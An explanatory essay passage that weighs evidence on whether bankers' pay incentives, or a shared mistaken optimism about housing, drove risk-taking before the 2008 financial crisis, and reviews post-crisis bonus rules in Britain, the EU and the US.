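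Whether the executives gained by taking so much risk depends on what they would have made by running their firms more cautiously. Suppose Grace runs a bank for eight years. With a cautious strategy, she can sell $20 million of shares a year and finish with shares worth $200 million, for a total of $360 million. With a risky strategy, the share price rises faster, so she can sell $50 million a year and finish with shares worth $500 million. If the bank collapses at the end, newspapers will report that she lost $500 million. But she has already made $400 million from selling shares, which is $40 million more than she would have made with the cautious strategy.

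If the collapse comes after three years, however, she has only $150 million and will wish she had been careful. Whether a pay scheme rewards recklessness therefore depends on how long the risk stays hidden and how quickly the executive can sell. Bear Stearns and Lehman made executives wait about five years before selling the shares they were awarded, a long time by industry standards. But the boom lasted most of a decade, so executives could sell shares from the early years well before it ended.

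Bebchuk and colleagues remove an argument against the incentive explanation, but they do not claim to prove it. They accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold everything. They also accept that the executives may have failed to recognize the risks, and so may have acted the same way under a better contract.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) extended the exercise to the chief executives of 14 large American financial institutions, and concluded that incentives did lead to excessive risk-taking. They found that the chief executives were about 30 times as likely to sell their bank's shares as to buy them on the open market. These sales are not strong evidence that the executives doubted their banks, because even a confident executive who receives much of her pay in one company's shares will sell some of them to spread her risk.

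### Whether banks did better when their chiefs held more shares

If bad incentives for chief executives caused the losses, banks whose chiefs had more at stake should have performed better during the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) tested this in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* by comparing chief executives' holdings and pay at 98 banks in 2006 with each bank's performance from July 2007 to the end of 2008.

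"Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis" found no sign that banks did better when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid their chiefs more in options, or a larger share of their pay in cash bonuses, did not do worse than others. The chiefs had not sold shares ahead of the crisis. On average, they lost at least $30 million each, but a few very large losses raised that figure, and the median loss was a little over $5 million.

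These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that chief executives enriched themselves at their shareholders' expense. They fit better with the idea that executives took risks they thought shareholders would want. But a bank's shareholders can want too much risk. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion, funded with only $5 billion of shareholders' money, and makes a bet with even odds of gaining or losing $10 billion. The shareholders gain $10 billion if the bet succeeds but lose only $5 billion if it fails, because lenders or the government must cover the rest. On average, the bet is worth $2.5 billion to the shareholders and nothing to everyone combined. A chief executive who owns a lot of shares has more reason to make it than one who owns none.

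Fahlenbrach and Stulz's test therefore counts against the explanation that chief executives' incentives led them to act against their shareholders' interests. It leaves open the possibility that they followed those interests too closely. The test also doesn't cover the incentives of people like Omar. A bank's chief executive could own a fortune in shares while the people choosing the bank's mortgage securities collected their bonuses on the first day.

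### Whether high pay caused the risk

Some of the firms that got into serious trouble, including Bear Stearns, Lehman, Citigroup and the insurer American International Group, had paid their executives unusually well for firms of their size. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) argue in *Yesterday's Heroes* that the firms' risk may have caused the high pay, rather than the other way round.

Suppose two firms each want their chief executive to own $5 million of shares, so that she cares how the firm performs. One is a quiet lender whose shares might fall 10% in a bad year, costing its chief $500,000. The other is a trading firm whose shares might fall 40%, costing its chief $2 million. If both executives dislike risk, the one at the trading firm will demand higher pay for the same job. The trading firm is also more likely to suffer in a crisis. An economist who compared the two would find that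 the better-paid executive ran the firm with the larger losses, although her pay had not led her to take extra risk.

To test this, Cheng and colleagues measured how volatile each firm's share price had been years before it set the pay in question, because later pay can't have caused earlier volatility. They found that firms with a risky past did pay more for their size. These firms also had more institutional investors, which are the owners best able to object to a pay package, so it is less likely that entrenched managers had simply awarded themselves high pay.

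The test is weak because pay practices can last as long as business models do. If a firm had paid its traders on short-run profit since the early 1990s, its early volatility might have resulted from that pay. The study is also mainly about how much executives earned, whereas the complaint about UBS concerned when and for what it paid its traders. Still, the study does show that a list of well-paid executives at failed banks is poor evidence of what caused the failures.

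### What changes when only the pay changes

A cleaner test gives similar people different contracts and compares what they do. Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) did this in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* with 209 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers made more than 14,000 assessments of loan applications from real small businesses, and the researchers already knew which loans had gone bad. Some officers earned a reward for every loan they approved, while others earned more when a loan they approved was repaid and lost money when it wasn't.

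The officers who stood to lose from defaults examined the applications more thoroughly and made more profitable decisions. This supports the claim that bankers respond to what their contracts reward. But when the researchers delayed the payment by three months, the officers put in less effort. A delayed bonus is worth less to the person waiting for it, so delay can weaken good incentives as well as bad ones.

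Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied an American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume they lent. Those officers made more and larger loans, and the default rate rose by 28%. A general decline in the economy can't explain the difference, because the bank changed the pay of only some of its officers.

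Together these results are the strongest evidence for the incentive explanation, because the researchers could see what the same kind of banker did under another contract. But they come from small loans, which one officer can investigate in an afternoon. They apply quite well to the mortgage brokers and lenders who supplied the boom, but less clearly to a desk buying $50 billion of CDOs, where the whole bank, the rating agencies and most of the market had already called the investment safe.

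### The case for a shared mistake

The main rival explanation is that bankers lost money on housing because, like almost everyone else, they were too optimistic about it. If so, they should have been optimistic with their own money too. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by tracing the home purchases and sales of 400 middle managers who worked in mortgage securitization, many of whom had attended an industry conference in 2006. They compared them with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housing and 400 lawyers.

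The securitization staff did not noticeably sell second homes, move somewhere cheaper or even put off buying, as people who knew that house prices were about to fall would have done. Between 2004 and 2006 some groups of them were particularly eager to buy second homes or trade up to more expensive ones, and their housing investments did worse overall than those of the comparison groups. A fall in house prices would threaten their jobs as well as their homes.

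This is very good evidence that the typical insider did not secretly expect a crash, but weaker evidence about other doubts. A manager could expect house prices to level off, which would be no reason to sell his home, and still suspect that the CDOs his desk handled were badly made. He might also accept some risk on a house because his family liked it. And the study describes the group's average behavior, so it can't rule out that a minority had serious doubts and kept quiet.

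Foote and colleagues base their case for distorted beliefs partly on what analysts wrote at the time. The 2005 Lehman Brothers study of subprime securities set out five scenarios with a probability for each.

| What happens to house prices | Probability | Losses on the mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
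| No growth for three years, then 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Lehman's analysts understood well what a fall in house prices would do. They called the last scenario a "meltdown" and gave it a 5% chance. National house prices then fell much further than that scenario assumed. Foote and colleagues take this as a sign that the models of borrower behavior were sound and that the error lay in the odds on house prices. Changing bonuses would not have corrected those odds.

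But the table is also a problem for their view. Its last two scenarios, with a combined probability of 20%, both have losses above 8%, the level at which Cordell and colleagues calculate that a CDO made from BBB tranches would be worthless. If the two sets of figures can be combined, even someone who shared Lehman's optimism should have seen about a one in five chance that such a CDO would become worthless. An AAA rating was plainly wrong at those odds, and people could have seen this without predicting the crash.

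Buyers could have missed it by trusting the rating and not doing the arithmetic. UBS seems to have done this. Its systems held too little information about the loans inside its securities, such as the year they were made, for anyone to assess the risk properly. Senior people at Citigroup gave their mortgage securities equally little attention. Its chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he would not have found it remarkable for the bank to hold $40 billion of top-rated mortgage securities. The co-head of its investment bank had spent less than 1% of his time on them.

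Such people were honestly mistaken, but incentives may have helped keep them that way. Omar earns nothing extra by spending a month on the loans behind a AAA security, and he loses his bonus if he finds a problem. If he never does this work, he won't develop the doubts it would raise, so he doesn't have to suppress them.

### Beliefs that pay may have shaped

Pay may also affect how people interpret evidence. Cole and colleagues asked their loan officers to rate the risk of each application. Officers who earned a reward for every approval rated the same loans as significantly safer than officers who shared in the losses. The officers in the study were trained professionals, many with years of experience. Some may have shaded their ratings to match their approvals, but being paid to approve loans may also have led officers to see them as safer.

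In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models how this kind of self-deception could spread. People in the model get some comfort from ignoring bad news but then make worse decisions. Suppose a trader's job and the value of his shares depend on his colleagues' choices as well as his own. If they would respond sensibly to a warning, the news is less frightening, and he can bear to face it. If they will ignore it and go on buying, the firm is in serious danger whatever he does. Facing the truth would then bring him a lot of worry and little benefit, so he ignores the warning too.

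The result would meet Bikhchandani and Sharma's test for herding, since the trader would have behaved differently if his colleagues had. But unlike Claire, who learned from Angela and Bob, he learns nothing from his colleagues, and he isn't trying to impress anyone, as Sam was. His belief in housing would be sincere, so he could have bought a second home in 2006. Cheng, Raina and Xiong's evidence is therefore equally compatible with beliefs distorted by incentives and beliefs that arose independently of pay.

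Separating the two would require people with the same information and different pay. The housing study's comparison groups, lawyers and stock analysts, come fairly close, because they read the same newspapers as the securitization staff but didn't earn their living from mortgages. The securitization staff were, if anything, more optimistic than these groups. But they may have gone into the business because they were already optimistic, and they spent their days among people who agreed with them.

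### Pay rules since the crisis

Governments have since changed bankers' pay by law, which provides another kind of test. If the old contracts caused much of the risk-taking, banks that had to abandon them should have become safer than comparable banks that didn't have to.

In its 2009 principles, the Forum asked firms to adjust bonuses for risk, reduce them after bad results and delay them until the outcome of the risk was clearer. It called pay "one factor among many" in the crisis. It also reported surveys in which more than 80% of market participants thought that pay had encouraged firms to build up risk, though the surveys measured opinion and bankers may have preferred this explanation to others. Later that year its successor, the Financial Stability Board, said that senior staff and others who could expose a firm to large risks should wait at least three years for 40% to 60% of their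 bonuses and receive at least half of their bonuses in shares. The leaders of the G20, the group of large economies, endorsed both sets of recommendations.

Large banks changed how they paid bonuses. UBS set aside a bonus pool of 4.3 billion Swiss francs for 2010 and deferred about 1.6 billion of it, or 36%. Under such a scheme, part of Omar's bonus would still be at risk when the securities failed, but he would already have received the rest.

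The European Union went further, and since 2014 has limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of their fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agree. Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, found that banks responded by raising fixed pay, and found no evidence that the banks most affected became less risky. On several measures, risk went up. One possible reason is that a cap reduces the penalty for failure as well as the reward for success. A banker with a salary of $1 million and a usual bonus of $2 million loses $2 million in a disastrous year. If his bank instead pays him a salary of $1.5 million and a usual bonus of $1.5 million, he loses only $1.5 million.

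Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) got a more encouraging result in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, which examined the British pay code introduced after the crisis. British banks contributed less to risk in the financial system afterward, though their chief executives also became more likely to leave. The British code mainly deferred pay, whereas the European limit restricted the size of bonuses, so the two findings are compatible. Neither isolates the effect of the pay rules, because regulators also made banks hold more capital and cash in the same years, and banks that had just been through a crisis would probably have been more cautious anyway.

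Britain has since loosened its rules. In October 2023 it abolished the bonus cap it had inherited from the EU. In October 2025 its regulators cut the time senior bankers must wait for their full bonuses from eight years to four, and let them receive part of the money from the first year. The EU kept its cap when it revised its main banking directive in 2024.

American lawmakers never set a cap. In 2010 they told regulators to ban pay that "encourages inappropriate risks" at financial firms. The regulators proposed rules in 2011 and 2016, and some of them tried again in 2024, but by the end of 2025 they had not put any into force. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed companies must recover bonuses from executives if the accounts behind them turn out to be wrong. That rule wouldn't apply to Omar, because he isn't an executive. His $7 million profit may also have been correct under the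 accounting rules on the day he booked it.
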